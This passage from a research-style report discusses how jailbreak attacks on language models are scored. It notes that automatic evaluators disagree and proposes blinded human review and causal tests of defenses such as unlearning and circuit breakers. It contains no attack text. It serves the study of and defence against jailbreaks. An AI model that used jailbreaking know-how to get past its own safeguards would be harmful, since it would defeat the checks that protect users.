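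Scoring can also create false differences. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automatic evaluators with human labels. The evaluators define success differently, so apparent progress from one study to the next can depend on which one the researchers used. When Li, Han and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human reviewers on automated attacks, it missed none of the harmful replies in their sample but often flagged incomplete answers and harmful text unrelated to the request. A decisive test would apply the same evaluator to both groups and have people check a sample without knowing which model wrote each reply. These reviewers would record refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant text separately, because unlearning and circuit breakers can both replace a harmful answer with nonsense.

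Even if a gain held up under all these tests, researchers would still need to test what causes it inside the model. Besides editing SafeKey's restatements, they could suppress HARC's harm direction and measure whether refusals fall more than in the control. If the auxiliary term works as intended, interfering with the signal it strengthens should remove most of the gain.
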